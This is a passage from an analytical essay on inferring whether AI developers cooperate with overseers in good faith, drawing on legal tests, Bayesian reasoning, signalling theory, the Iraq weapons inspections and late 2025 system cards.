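A passage of international law seems to require more. In the 1960s West Germany could not agree with Denmark and the Netherlands on how to divide the North Sea seabed. The two smaller countries wanted boundaries equidistant from the coasts, which would have given West Germany a small share because its coastline curves inwards. The International Court of Justice held, by eleven votes to six, that the equidistance method was not obligatory and that the three states should agree on boundaries in accordance with equitable principles. *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969) requires the negotiations to be meaningful, which they are not when either party "insists upon its own position without contemplating any modification of it".

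The earlier talks had not met that standard. Denmark and the Netherlands had believed that the equidistance rule bound Germany, so they had seen no reason to change their position. The court did not accuse them of bad faith. It sent the parties back to negotiate with a correct understanding of the law, and treaties signed in 1971 gave Germany a larger area.

The Atlanta hotel might have done badly under this formula. The difference is probably that American labour law allows economic pressure to determine the terms, while the three North Sea states had to reach an equitable division however strong each was. An employer under American law may therefore hold out because it expects to win.

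A state that accuses another of negotiating in bad faith has to prove it. In the International Court of Justice's *Application of Interim Accord* (2011), the country now called North Macedonia complained that Greece had objected to its joining NATO. Greece replied, among other things, that North Macedonia had failed to negotiate in good faith in the dispute over its name. The court held that Greece had not met its burden of proof on that point and had itself broken the agreement between the two countries.

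### Credit for helping an investigation

A company under investigation can often choose to do only what the law requires. To encourage companies to do more, enforcement agencies offer lighter treatment to those that help, and must then judge whether the help was real.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial reporting, set out its approach in an October 2001 report. An accounting controller at a subsidiary of Seaboard Corporation had falsified the books. When Seaboard found out, it dismissed her, told the public and the Commission that it would restate its accounts, and handed over the results of its internal investigation, including interview notes. It did not invoke attorney-client privilege. The Commission acted against the controller but not against the company.

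The report lists questions that the Commission would consider in later cases. Lawyers now group them under four headings, known as the Seaboard factors:

| Factor | Examples of what the Commission considers |
|---|---|
| Self-policing | Whether the company had effective controls, and how it discovered the misconduct |
| Self-reporting | Whether it told the public and regulators promptly and completely |
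| Remediation | How long it took to respond, and whether it disciplined those responsible |
| Cooperation | Whether it volunteered information that investigators had not requested and might not have found |

The Commission also considers who carried out the company's internal review and whether any outside reviewers had done other work for the company. It did not promise leniency, and a company that does well on every factor may still face charges.

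Under its corporate enforcement policy, revised in May 2025, the Justice Department's Criminal Division will decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily discloses its misconduct, cooperates fully and promptly fixes the problem, as long as there are no aggravating circumstances such as especially serious harm. The company still has to give up its profits from the offence. In August 2025 the Department declined to prosecute the insurer Liberty Mutual, which had reported that its Indian subsidiary had bribed officials at state-owned banks. The company paid about $4.7 million.

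Disclosure counts as voluntary under this policy only if the company had no existing duty to disclose, came forward before exposure was imminent, and can show that it acted promptly. The first two conditions make sense as tests of willingness because a company that reports what it must, or what a journalist is about to publish, shows little about what it would have done otherwise.

Full cooperation means volunteering the relevant facts as well as answering questions. The company must preserve documents and make employees available for interview, though it need not give up legal privilege. If it says that a foreign privacy law prevents it from handing something over, it must show that this is true and look for another lawful way to provide the material. The Supreme Court applied much the same idea to the employer that pleaded poverty, which was also expected to support its claim.

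Under the European Commission's 2006 Leniency Notice, the first member of a cartel to come forward with sufficient evidence can receive complete immunity from fines. To keep that immunity, the company must cooperate "genuinely, fully, on a continuous basis and expeditiously". It must supply all relevant evidence promptly, answer questions and make its staff available. It must not have destroyed, falsified or concealed evidence, even while it was still considering whether to apply. It must also keep its application secret until the Commission issues formal objections, unless the Commission agrees otherwise.

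Deltafina, an Italian tobacco processor, lost its immunity for breaching that last kind of obligation. It reported a cartel in 2002 under an earlier version of the notice, which did not expressly mention secrecy. Before the Commission could carry out surprise inspections, Deltafina told its competitors at a meeting that it had applied, which gave the rest of the cartel a chance to destroy evidence. The company argued that the Commission already knew Deltafina would find it hard to keep the application secret. The Commission answered that Deltafina had disclosed the application voluntarily and had not reported doing so. Although Deltafina had provided valuable evidence, the Commission withdrew its immunity and fined it €30 million. The EU's highest court dismissed the company's final appeal in 2014.

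None of these agencies requires a good motive. A company that confesses only to avoid a fine can still earn full credit if its help is complete. This makes the agencies' task easier than a labour board's, because they can judge the quality of the help without deciding why the company gave it.

### Lost and withheld evidence

A court that draws an adverse inference assumes that missing evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost or withheld it. The court is also assuming that the party had something to hide, so the law limits when it may draw one.

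In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence, such as emails and chat messages. It applies in stages:

1. The party should have preserved the information because it was involved in a lawsuit or expected one.
2. It lost the information by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it.
3. Nobody can restore or replace the information through further disclosure.
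4. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm.
5. The judge may presume that the information was unfavourable, or tell a jury that it may or must do so, only after finding that the party acted "with the intent to deprive another party" of its use. The same finding allows the judge to decide the whole case against that party.

Before the current version took effect in December 2015, some courts allowed the inference when a party had merely been negligent. The committee that drafted the change explained that this was a mistake because a careless party loses favorable evidence as well as unfavorable evidence, so courts can infer little from the loss about what the evidence contained. A party that destroys evidence on purpose has probably looked at it, or at least has a reason to fear it.

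The party asking for the inference usually has to prove intent. Courts disagree about how strong the proof must be. Because few companies write down that they are destroying evidence, judges normally infer intent from circumstances.

Judge James Donato inferred Google's intent from its conduct in litigation over its app store. Google's internal chat messages disappeared after 24 hours unless someone in the conversation turned on its history, and the company left that choice to individual employees even after the lawsuits began. Google said it had taken reasonable steps by telling the employees concerned not to discuss the case in chats and to save any relevant messages. In March 2023, Donato decided that the company had intended to keep the messages out of the litigation. That December, he allowed the jury to infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google, and the jury found for its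 opponent, Epic Games.

Judge Amit Mehta considered the same practice in the government's case against Google's search business. In August 2024 he found that Google had broken competition law, but he declined to impose sanctions for the missing chats because doing so would not have changed his conclusions. An adverse inference is useful only when the remaining evidence leaves the question open. Mehta still warned that a company that leaves employees to preserve evidence does so at its own peril.

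When evidence still exists but a party disobeys a court order to produce it, an American judge may treat the disputed facts as established. International judges have been more hesitant to draw conclusions from a refusal, especially when it concerns security. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, Britain refused to produce certain naval orders, citing naval secrecy, and the judges drew no conclusion from the refusal. But they let Britain prove its claims against Albania by indirect evidence, because Albania had exclusive control of the waters where mines had struck British ships. The judges inferred that Albania knew about the mines, since it kept a close watch on the channel. An accuser who cannot get the evidence may therefore be allowed to rely on indirect proof, even if the judges draw no adverse inference from a refusal to produce it.

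### Comparing the tests

The table gives the main features of each test. Cooperation credit takes two rows because the American and European rules differ.

| Area of law | What the decision-maker judges | Conduct that counts against a party | Burden of proof | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US labour law | Whether an employer sincerely seeks agreement | The seven signs; claiming inability to pay and refusing proof | The Board's General Counsel | Atlanta hotel: complaint dismissed. Truitt Manufacturing: bad faith |
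| Rome Statute, Article 17(2) | Whether a state genuinely wants to prosecute | Shielding; unjustified delay; lack of independence | The state, once others raise a substantiated doubt | Al-Senussi: Libya kept the case. Gaddafi: Libya lost on ability |
| International negotiation | Whether talks are genuine and meaningful | Breaking off talks; abnormal delay; ignoring agreed procedures; refusing to consider any change | The state alleging bad faith | Lake Lanoux: France won. North Sea: parties told to negotiate again |
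| US cooperation credit | Whether a company's help deserves leniency | Late or partial disclosure; waiting for questions; a compromised internal review | In practice, the company | Seaboard: no action against the company |
| EU cartel leniency | Whether cooperation was genuine, full and continuous | Concealing or destroying evidence; revealing the application | In practice, the company | Deltafina: immunity lost |
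| US Rule 37(e) | Whether a party meant to deprive its opponent of evidence | Failing to preserve evidence, with that intent | Usually the party seeking the inference | Google app store: jury allowed to infer the worst |

The burden of proof generally falls on the party that accuses another of bad faith, as it did on Greece. A party that seeks a benefit for its own good conduct, such as immunity from a fine or, for Libya, the right to keep a case, generally has to show that it qualifies. A company's conduct could therefore be too ambiguous either to prove bad faith or to earn it any credit.

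### The signs they share

Unexplained delay is a factor in almost all these tests, and each of them allows for a good explanation. The Rome Statute refers to "unjustified" delay and the Lake Lanoux tribunal to "abnormal" delay. Al-Senussi's case suggests that what a state does during a delay is more informative than how long the delay lasts. Libya could show that it had conducted interviews month after month, which would be hard to explain if it had merely been waiting.

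Only labour law expressly treats sending people who lack the authority to decide as a sign of bad faith, but something similar happened in the dispute over a lake in the Pyrenees. In 1949 France and Spain referred the dispute to a commission of engineers that could study it but not settle it, and *Lake Lanoux* records that the commission went dormant without doing any useful work. A lack of authority is worrying only if the party could have supplied that authority. Libya's government had no power over the militia in Zintan, and the judges treated this as inability.

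A party can retreat from agreed points by withdrawing agreed terms in labour law, or by disregarding agreed procedures in international negotiation. EU leniency rules address such retreats by requiring continuous cooperation. A party can have a good reason to change its mind, such as new information. Without one, a retreat suggests that the party made the original concession for show or to gain time.

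Unsupported claims count against a party most clearly when it alone holds the proof. The employer that said it was short of money could have shown its books, and a company that relies on foreign privacy law can usually obtain a legal opinion. Libya told the International Criminal Court that Libyan judges could order protection for witnesses, but it provided no evidence of a working programme. The court was not persuaded, but it did not conclude that Libya was lying. It disregarded the claim and relied on what Libya had proved. That seems the right response to most unsupported claims.

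The Rome Statute expressly lists lack of independence as a sign of unwillingness, and the Seaboard report considers it by looking at who reviewed the company's conduct and what other work they had done for the company. Lack of independence is weaker evidence than the other signs because it concerns who made a judgment rather than what they did, and a company's regular lawyers may investigate it honestly. That is probably why the Rome Statute also requires conduct inconsistent with an intent to prosecute.

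Under these tests, some signs also count in a party's favour, including offers that improve over time, steady work during a delay, and volunteered information. Judges weigh these together with the unfavourable signs and rarely decide a case on a single sign, except where a party has deliberately destroyed evidence.

### Where the comparison with AI oversight fails

Labour boards and courts know roughly how a normal case goes. The American labour board had been hearing disputes for almost fifty years when it ruled on the Atlanta hotel, so it could tell when a party had cancelled unusually many meetings or made an unusually extreme demand. Overseers of AI developers have much less to compare a company with. The EU Code's 20 business days for most outside tests is one of the few reference points. There is no settled view of how quickly a developer should provide a version of its model without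 refusal training, or how much of the model's reasoning an evaluator should see.

Comparing developers helps a little, but there are only a few of them, and they may all be slow for the same bad reason. Comparing a developer with its own past conduct may be more useful, much as Justice Frankfurter wanted the labour board to consider the parties' earlier relations. But testing methods change quickly, and access that was generous for last year's model may be inadequate for this year's.

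The laws on AI developers are also so new that there are few precedents, and none yet on what good faith means in the Code's clause on late reports. The labour cases suggest how much disagreement to expect. Even with decades of rulings to guide them, officials reached opposite conclusions about the Atlanta hotel, where the facts were undisputed, and did so twice about the Washington hospital. Evaluators also usually lack the means courts have to correct a mistaken inference, such as appeals, sworn testimony and the power to compel documents.

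The biggest difference between these areas of law and AI oversight is that much of the cooperation with AI overseers is voluntary. An employer that refuses to back up its claim that it cannot pay already has a duty to bargain, and a litigant that deletes its messages already has a duty to keep them. A developer that turns down a request from METR or the UK AI Security Institute usually breaks no duty. Cooperation credit is a closer comparison, since companies choose whether to seek it, but a prosecutor can charge a company that refuses to help. An independent evaluator can only decline to vouch for the model, or say publicly that it did not get the access it wanted.

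This can also make an open developer look worse than a closed one. The Atlanta hotel was required to attend its meetings, so it left a record for the Board to judge. A developer that admits no evaluators leaves no such record, because it has no deadlines to miss or promises to them to withdraw. One that admits several will eventually do something that resembles a sign of bad faith.

The legal tests transfer best where a developer has a duty. A late or unsupported answer to a formal request for information from the European Commission under the AI Act is much like a late or unsupported answer in court. California's rule that developers keep unredacted copies of their published safety documents resembles a duty to preserve evidence, so a developer that lost one would need to explain the loss. Labour law lets an employer use its stronger bargaining position to hold out on wages. A developer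 may bargain just as hard over the terms of an evaluator's access, but even under these duties it should not be allowed to bargain over what its test results were.

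## What conduct can and cannot reveal about motive

Overseers of AI developers don't have decades of past cases to draw on, as a labour board does, but they can use a rule from probability theory to work out how far a piece of conduct should change their minds.

To keep things simple, suppose a developer is either sincere, meaning that it cooperates in good faith, or strategic, meaning that it cooperates in order to influence the overseer's conclusion. The overseer starts with an estimate of how likely the developer is to be sincere and expresses it as odds. A probability of 0.70, for example, gives odds of 0.70 to 0.30, or about 2.33 to 1. When the developer does something, the overseer revises those odds with Bayes' rule:

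posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the overseer's odds, before observing the conduct, that the developer is sincere rather than strategic. The posterior odds are the overseer's odds after observing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a sincere developer would act this way, divided by the probability that a strategic one would. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the developer is sincere, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

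If sincere and insincere developers are equally likely to act in a certain way, the overseer learns nothing about motive when a developer does so. Large developers in California must publish a transparency report with each new model, so publishing one is almost no evidence of sincerity. The US Justice Department follows the same logic when it refuses to treat a disclosure as voluntary if the company already had a duty to make it.

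When a developer delivers evidence late, the overseer has to compare how often a strategic developer would be late with how often a sincere one would. It is easy to consider only the first half of this ratio and suspect the developer because a strategic one might also have been late.

### A missed deadline

Suppose the overseer's estimate that the developer is sincere is 0.70, and the developer then misses a deadline for handing over test results. The overseer thinks that a sincere developer would miss the deadline with probability 0.3, because engineers fall ill and tests break, and that a strategic one would miss it with probability 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6. Multiplying the prior odds of 2.33 to 1 by 0.6 gives posterior odds of 1.4 to 1, or a probability of about 0.58.

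After one missed deadline, the developer is therefore still more likely to be sincere than not. If it misses more deadlines for unrelated reasons, the overseer multiplies the odds that it is sincere by 0.6 each time. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for an overseer that started out suspicious.

| Independent misses | Estimate, starting at 0.70 | Estimate, starting at 0.30 |
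|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

These two overseers agree on the facts and on how much weight each fact deserves, but they still disagree widely after three misses because they started with different views of the company. When two evaluators reach different views of a company, it helps to check whether they disagree about its recent conduct or about its reputation.

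The overseer also has to count the deadlines that the developer meets. A sincere developer meets each deadline with probability 0.7 and a strategic one with probability 0.5, so each deadline met has a likelihood ratio of 1.4 in favor of sincerity. If the developer misses three of ten deadlines, the overseer's estimate of the probability that it is sincere rises from 0.70 to about 0.84, since three misses in ten is what the overseer would expect of a sincere developer. An overseer that counted only the three misses would lower its estimate to 0.34.

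These estimates depend on probabilities that an overseer has to guess. If sincere developers miss deadlines with probability 0.4 rather than 0.3, three independent misses lower the estimate only to about 0.54. The rule is probably more useful for identifying which guesses matter than for producing a reliable number.

Dividing developers into sincere and strategic also fails to account for disorganised ones. A sincere but disorganised company might miss half its deadlines, just as a strategic one does. Once the overseer knows that a company is disorganised in everything, even where it has nothing to gain, its lateness is no longer evidence about its motive.

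### Misses with a shared cause

Multiplying by 0.6 three times is correct only if the three misses are independent. Suppose all three sets of results were to come from the same computing cluster, which failed in March. Once the developer had missed the first deadline, it was bound to miss the other two whether it was sincere or strategic. The second and third misses therefore each have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the estimate stays at 0.58.

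Most cases fall in between. A developer that misses one deadline because its evaluation team is too small will probably miss the next. The overseer might put the probability of each further miss at 0.8 for a sincere developer and 0.9 for a strategic one. Three misses would then lower the estimated probability that the developer is sincere to about 0.53.

The cause of a missed deadline may be evidence of motive. A computing cluster failure is about as likely at a sincere company as at a strategic one, but a company can choose to keep its evaluation team small. If the developer has hired hundreds of engineers since the first missed deadline but nobody for that team, its hiring is probably better evidence of motive than the missed deadlines are.

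The same caution applies to testimony. If three newspapers report that a company hid a test result, but all three got the story from the same former employee, the overseer has only one witness.

### Cheap talk

Developers also tell overseers that they welcome scrutiny. Economists call such a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, true or false, and the listener can't check it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a graduate lecture at MIT, describes such talk as useless when the listener has two possible responses and the speaker always prefers the same one. Sincere and strategic developers both want the overseer to trust them, so both will say they welcome scrutiny.

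Talk can be informative when the two sides' interests partly agree. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't and a listener whose response affects them both. It proves that the speaker will reveal only a range within which the truth lies, and that talk becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more alike.

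A small example shows how this works. A developer knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, and to the overseer every value is equally likely. The overseer wants to give the developer exactly as much freedom as the model's safety justifies. The developer always wants 0.1 more than that. (Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants.) If the overseer believed precise figures, a developer at 0.5 would claim 0.6, so the overseer can't believe precise figures. But it can believe a developer that says only whether its model is above or below 0.3:

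1. If the overseer hears "below 0.3", it allows the average of that range, which is 0.15. If it hears "above 0.3", it allows 0.65.
2. A developer at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no reason to prefer either answer.
3. A developer below 0.3 is better off with 0.15 and a developer above it is better off with 0.65, so neither gains by lying.

A developer that wanted only 0.05 more than the overseer could credibly distinguish three ranges, but one that wanted 0.25 more couldn't credibly say anything. An overseer may therefore have good reason to believe a developer's blunt warning that its model is dangerous and to give little weight to a precise, reassuring figure.

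Most formal statements to a regulator carry some risk of a penalty for lying. The European Commission, for example, can fine a developer for a misleading answer, so a signed reply to it deserves more weight than the same words in an interview. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, describes a continuum from situations where people can lie freely to situations where they can withhold information but can't lie about it. The closer a developer is to the second end, the more an overseer can infer from what it leaves out.

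### Signals that cost something

Conduct can be convincing where talk isn't, if it is harder for a developer acting in bad faith than for one acting in good faith. The economist Michael Spence explained this in 1973 using education. Employers can't see how able an applicant is. But if able people find studying easier, they may think a degree is worth the effort when others don't. Employers can then identify able applicants by their degrees, even if the applicants learned nothing useful.

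A signal separates sincere developers from strategic ones when it costs a sincere developer less than the overseer's trust is worth, and costs a strategic developer more:

cost to a sincere developer < value of being trusted < cost to a strategic developer

Suppose trust is worth $100 million to either kind of developer, perhaps because it leads to quicker launches. The costs below are invented.

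| Conduct | Cost if sincere | Cost if strategic | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing an advisory board | $5 million | $5 million | Both |
| Letting an evaluator test a version without refusal training and publish the results | $20 million | $170 million | Only the sincere developer |
| Donating to safety research | $150 million | $150 million | Neither, if trust is the only reward |

The evaluation hurts the strategic developer more because that developer has bad results it doesn't want anyone to find. A sincere developer gives up more by donating than by being evaluated, but the donation is a poor signal because a strategic developer would pay exactly the same. An overseer should therefore ask how much more the conduct would have hurt a company with something to hide than one without.

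Even a good signal can fail to reveal motive. A strategic developer whose current model happens to be safe can invite evaluators in at a cost of $20 million, like any other developer. The overseer then gets useful evidence that this model is safe, but doesn't learn what the company would have done with a dangerous one. The signal can also fail if trust becomes more valuable. If a more profitable model makes trust worth $300 million, a strategic developer may accept $170 million in damage to obtain it, and the overseer can no longer use the signal to distinguish it from a developer acting in good faith.

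### When developers know the signs

Signs of good faith also become less informative once developers know that an overseer is looking for them. Suppose that sincere developers meet 70% of an overseer's deadlines and strategic developers meet 50%, so the likelihood ratio of a punctual reply is 1.4 in favor of sincerity. The overseer then publishes a checklist with prompt replies at the top, and both groups hire people to make sure that every reply arrives on time. Both now meet 90% of their deadlines, so the ratio falls to 1 and punctuality no longer helps the overseer distinguish them. A measure tends to stop being a good one when people start aiming at it, which economists call Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

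Signs of good faith lose their value as evidence fastest when a company can copy them without doing what they were supposed to indicate. A company may reply on time but say nothing useful, or set up a safety board with no power, as in the symbolic compliance that Edelman found in American workplaces. Other signs are harder to fake in this way. If a strategic developer imitates a sincere one by sending the evaluator every transcript of every test, the evaluator can no longer infer much about the developer's motive, but it still gets the transcripts.

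Checklists also change what sincere companies do. A safety team that has to answer every letter within ten days may have less time to check that its answers are right.

An overseer could publish what developers must do but choose at random which records to examine, so that developers can't tidy up only the transcripts it will read. If it kept its checklist secret instead, developers wouldn't know what it expected of them, and nobody could tell whether it was treating them equally.

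### Weapons inspections in Iraq

The United Nations inspections in Iraq in 2002 and 2003 show that an inference from conduct can be badly wrong even when much of the suspicion is justified.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, and said economic sanctions would stay in place until it did. Iraq often obstructed the inspectors, who left in December 1998. In November 2002, Resolution 1441 gave Iraq a "final opportunity to comply" (UN, 2002). It required immediate, unconditional and active cooperation, so Iraq had to volunteer evidence as well as let inspectors in.

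Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat in charge of chemical, biological and missile inspections in Iraq, reported to the Security Council two months after they resumed. In *An Update on Inspection*, Blix (2003) distinguished cooperation on process from cooperation on substance. Iraq had done rather well on process, which meant practical matters such as access. Inspectors had entered every site they asked to see, including presidential sites and private homes, and had been delayed only once. Iraq had also helped them set up offices, though it wouldn't guarantee the safety of a surveillance plane without extra conditions.

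Cooperating on substance meant declaring the weapons programmes and either handing over what remained or proving that nothing did. "It is not enough to open doors," Blix told the Council. Iraq had delivered a declaration of about 12,000 pages on time. The declaration contained useful new material on missiles and biotechnology, but most of it reprinted old documents and didn't appear to settle any open questions. Iraq's figures for chemical bombs differed from those in an air force document by 6,500. Iraq also said it had destroyed about 8,500 litres of anthrax in 1991, but gave no convincing evidence. A table showing imports of material for growing bacteria was missing from a document that Iraq resubmitted, and the pages had been renumbered.

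An AI developer is likewise cooperating only on process if it gives an evaluator a working login on the first morning and answers every email, but never explains why it abandoned eight of its twelve biology tests. This approach is tempting for a strategic developer because process is the part of cooperation that outsiders can easily see and count.

Blix was careful about what he inferred from Iraq's conduct. He said his inspectors presumed neither that Iraq had forbidden weapons nor that it had none. But the American and British governments concluded that Iraq was hiding weapons, and a US-led coalition invaded in March 2003. Scholars still disagree about how much that conclusion caused the war. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into those who think the main reason was fear of Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists, and those who think it was a desire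 to preserve American dominance.

*Regime Strategic Intent* and its companion chapters (Iraq Survey Group, 2004) report that the coalition's search for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in Iraq found only a small number of old chemical munitions. The group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and it found no credible sign that production had resumed. Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991, and his government had abandoned its biological programme in late 1995.

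But Iraq had not been honest either. According to the Iraq Survey Group, it knowingly kept giving the UN false information about its old biological weapons right up to the war. Saddam also wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. Blix had therefore been right that Iraq was failing to cooperate on substance, but it was a mistake to infer from this what Iraq was hiding.

### Why a country without weapons acted guilty

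Iraq had other reasons to behave suspiciously. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the failure for the CIA, describes several in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). Scientists wouldn't account for some missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and were afraid of his anger. Saddam feared that unlimited inspections would help the United States find and kill him. He also wanted Iran to believe that he might still have the weapons. According to RFE/RL's report on the search team's findings, this bluff left many senior Iraqi officers unsure until late 2002 whether the weapons existed.

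Past lies also made honesty risky for Iraq. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues that further admissions and further denials both made the UN less likely to lift sanctions. Iraq's leaders also had trouble controlling their own officials. The Belfer Center, which hosted a seminar on her research, notes that officials kept acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995. An AI developer that once concealed a test result could face the same dilemma, since admitting it would cast doubt on everything else the company had reported.

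Each of these reasons made suspicious behaviour more likely from a country without weapons, and so brought the likelihood ratio closer to 1. Few outsiders took them seriously at the time. The CIA's review of the failure, obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), blamed analysts for not looking at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism". The review also says that most of what Iraq was saying by the end of 1995 was accurate, in a passage reproduced in PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012).

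The rewards for honesty were also unclear. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, points out that the American and British strategy did nothing to assure Saddam that he would stay in power if he disarmed. If a party would gain nothing by proving its innocence, its failure to do so is weak evidence of guilt. An evaluator that criticises open and closed companies equally harshly will therefore learn less from a company's refusal to share information.

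### How the analysts went wrong

In Jervis's account, the analysts treated Iraqi deception as a fact rather than a hypothesis they could test. They never asked what they would expect to see if the weapons were absent rather than hidden. One CIA memo cited years of fruitless searches as a sign that Iraq had hidden its biological production units well. When Saddam let the inspectors back in, American intelligence attributed this partly to his confidence that they would find nothing. Charles Duelfer, who led the later search, told the US Senate that letting them in had been a "key indicator" that Iraq had no large stockpiles (PBS, 2004). Duelfer had the benefit of hindsight, but analysts could have considered the same interpretation in 2002.

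Under Bayes' rule, a search's success and its failure can't both be evidence of weapons, however well the weapons are hidden. Suppose an analyst thinks that Iraq has hidden weapons with probability 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, and that a search has an even chance of finding them if they exist. One fruitless search lowers the odds to 2 to 1, and a second, independent one lowers them to 1 to 1, a probability of 0.5. If Iraq hides weapons so well that each search has only a one in ten chance of finding them, the first failure is nearly worthless as evidence of innocence, but it still lowers the probability slightly, to about 0.78.

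An overseer that distrusts an AI developer could make the same mistake. If it reads a high score on a dangerous task as proof that the model is dangerous, and a low score as proof that the developer rigged the test, no result could change its mind.

The analysts also treated evidence as support for their view when it fitted the alternatives just as well. They took Iraq's use of front companies to buy equipment as a sign of forbidden programmes, but Iraq bought legitimate goods that way too. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, played the Security Council an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi commander told another to remove references to nerve agents. Powell presented it as obstruction. A later Pentagon study, described in Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, concluded that this reading was wrong. Jervis notes that the order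 could have been an attempt to show that Iraq had abandoned its programmes.

Some of the evidence was also less independent than it looked. Intelligence officers described their sources to the analysts only in general terms, and the description of one source could change from report to report, so the analysts thought there were more sources than there were. Much of the case for mobile biological laboratories depended on a single Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made his story up. Some officials thought they could check his information by seeing whether it fitted what they already believed. It fitted well, but he may have looked it up on the internet.

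Jervis doubts that better methods would have produced the right answer about Iraq's weapons. Saddam had built and used such weapons before, had strong reasons to want them again, and had no other obvious motive for obstructing the inspectors, so Jervis thinks careful analysts would and should still have judged that Iraq probably had active programmes, though with much less certainty. He criticises the analysts mainly for not realising that their confidence came much more from Saddam's past than from new reports. An overseer can guard against this mistake by writing down what it thought of a developer before the latest evaluation, and then how much each new piece of evidence changed that view.

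Neither the British nor the American agencies revised their estimates in the last month before the war, when Iraq was finally cooperating and the inspectors were still finding no weapons programmes. Jervis finds this puzzling. He suspects that American intelligence officers had realised by the end of 2002 that the war would happen whatever they wrote, and had stopped working seriously on the question. If he is right, part of the failure was unrelated to how anyone interpreted Iraq's conduct.

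### How South Africa convinced inspectors

In the same speech, Blix contrasted Iraq with South Africa, which had chosen on its own to give up its nuclear weapons and had welcomed inspection as a way to create confidence. South Africa dismantled its six bombs, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and revealed in March 1993 that the bombs had existed. It then let the International Atomic Energy Agency visit the former weapons sites and question the people who had worked there. The agency found no sign that South Africa had kept anything back.

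South Africa destroyed its bombs before any inspector saw them, as Iraq did with its undeclared chemical weapons, and it shredded the designs. It also kept its former weapons programme secret for more than a year and a half after joining the treaty. An analyst who looked only for secrecy and missing documents might have found the two countries rather similar.

But South Africa could offer evidence that would have exposed a lie. A bomb of the kind it built needs tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and the plant that made the uranium had kept operating records for years. Inspectors could use those records to calculate how much the plant had produced and compare the total with what South Africa handed over. Opening the records would have been a serious risk only if South Africa had kept a bomb.

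Iraq secretly destroyed weapons in 1991 and tried to erase the evidence of its biological programme, so by 2002 it would have struggled to prove even a true account. An AI developer that deletes the results of an abandoned test takes a similar risk, because even if the results were harmless, it will have no way to show that later.

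## Delay and withheld access

Evidence about a model helps an overseer only if it arrives before the decision it bears on. A developer can therefore prevent an accurate judgment, without lying or refusing a request, by providing the evidence after the model has gone on sale. Delay is a tactic when a developer postpones evidence or access because it expects a better-informed overseer to reach a conclusion the developer doesn't want.

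Slowness, caution and late discovery can all look the same from outside. A slow developer would be just as late with good news as with bad. A cautious one holds something back because sharing it is risky, for example if someone might steal the model's weights. A developer that hasn't yet found a problem has nothing to report.

The harm from delay also depends on what is late. A late system card leaves customers using a model for weeks without knowing its risks, but it does arrive. A late incident report may leave victims exposed to harm they could have protected themselves against. If an evaluator gets too little time before a release, the loss is harder to see, because the developer can truthfully say that outsiders tested the model. If the developer refuses or postpones access altogether, there is no outside result, but anyone who looks for one can see that it is missing.

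### Telling tactical delay from other kinds

An overseer can ask five questions about any delay:

1. Did the developer give a reason at the time? A reason offered before anyone complains is more believable than one that appears after a newspaper calls.
2. Does the delay outlast the reason? If a broken computing cluster held up the results, they should arrive soon after the repair.
3. Who gains from the delay? This is weak evidence, since almost any developer gains when bad news comes late, whatever caused the lateness.
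4. Did the developer delay the release too?
5. Did it offer a substitute in the meantime, such as partial results, an earlier version of the model or a briefing?

The fourth question is probably the most useful, because a strategic developer wants the model on sale before the evidence comes out, and delaying the launch as well would defeat that purpose. If a test breaks and needs two more weeks, a sincere developer might postpone the launch with probability 0.5, and a strategic one with probability 0.1. Postponing then has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of sincerity. Going ahead has a ratio of 0.5 divided by 0.9, or about 0.56, which is only mild evidence against it. On these invented figures, an overseer should give a lot of credit to a company that postpones a launch for its evaluators, but shouldn't conclude much from one that goes ahead.

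### Late system cards

Three developers released prominent models in 2025 without a system card or its equivalent.

| Model | Released | Safety document | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | The release was experimental, and a card would follow when the model became generally available |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No separate card | GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model |
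| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

Google gave its reason for the delay early and published the model card before the model became generally available in June, which was the date it had implied. But calling the model "experimental" was a poor reason for the delay, because within days of the launch Google was offering it to everyone who used its free app, and the label did not change the risks they faced.

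OpenAI's explanation was prompt and clear, and outsiders could argue with it. Two days later the company released a stronger model, o3, with a system card. But OpenAI was deciding for itself which of its models needed a card. xAI's adviser said whether tests existed, but did not explain why the results stayed unpublished for six weeks.

A missing model card in 2025 was weak evidence about any one company's motives, because three of the leading companies released models without one within four months. It would be stronger evidence now, because a large developer would violate California's SB 53 if it repeated the six-week gap between Grok 4's release and its model card.

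### Shortened testing

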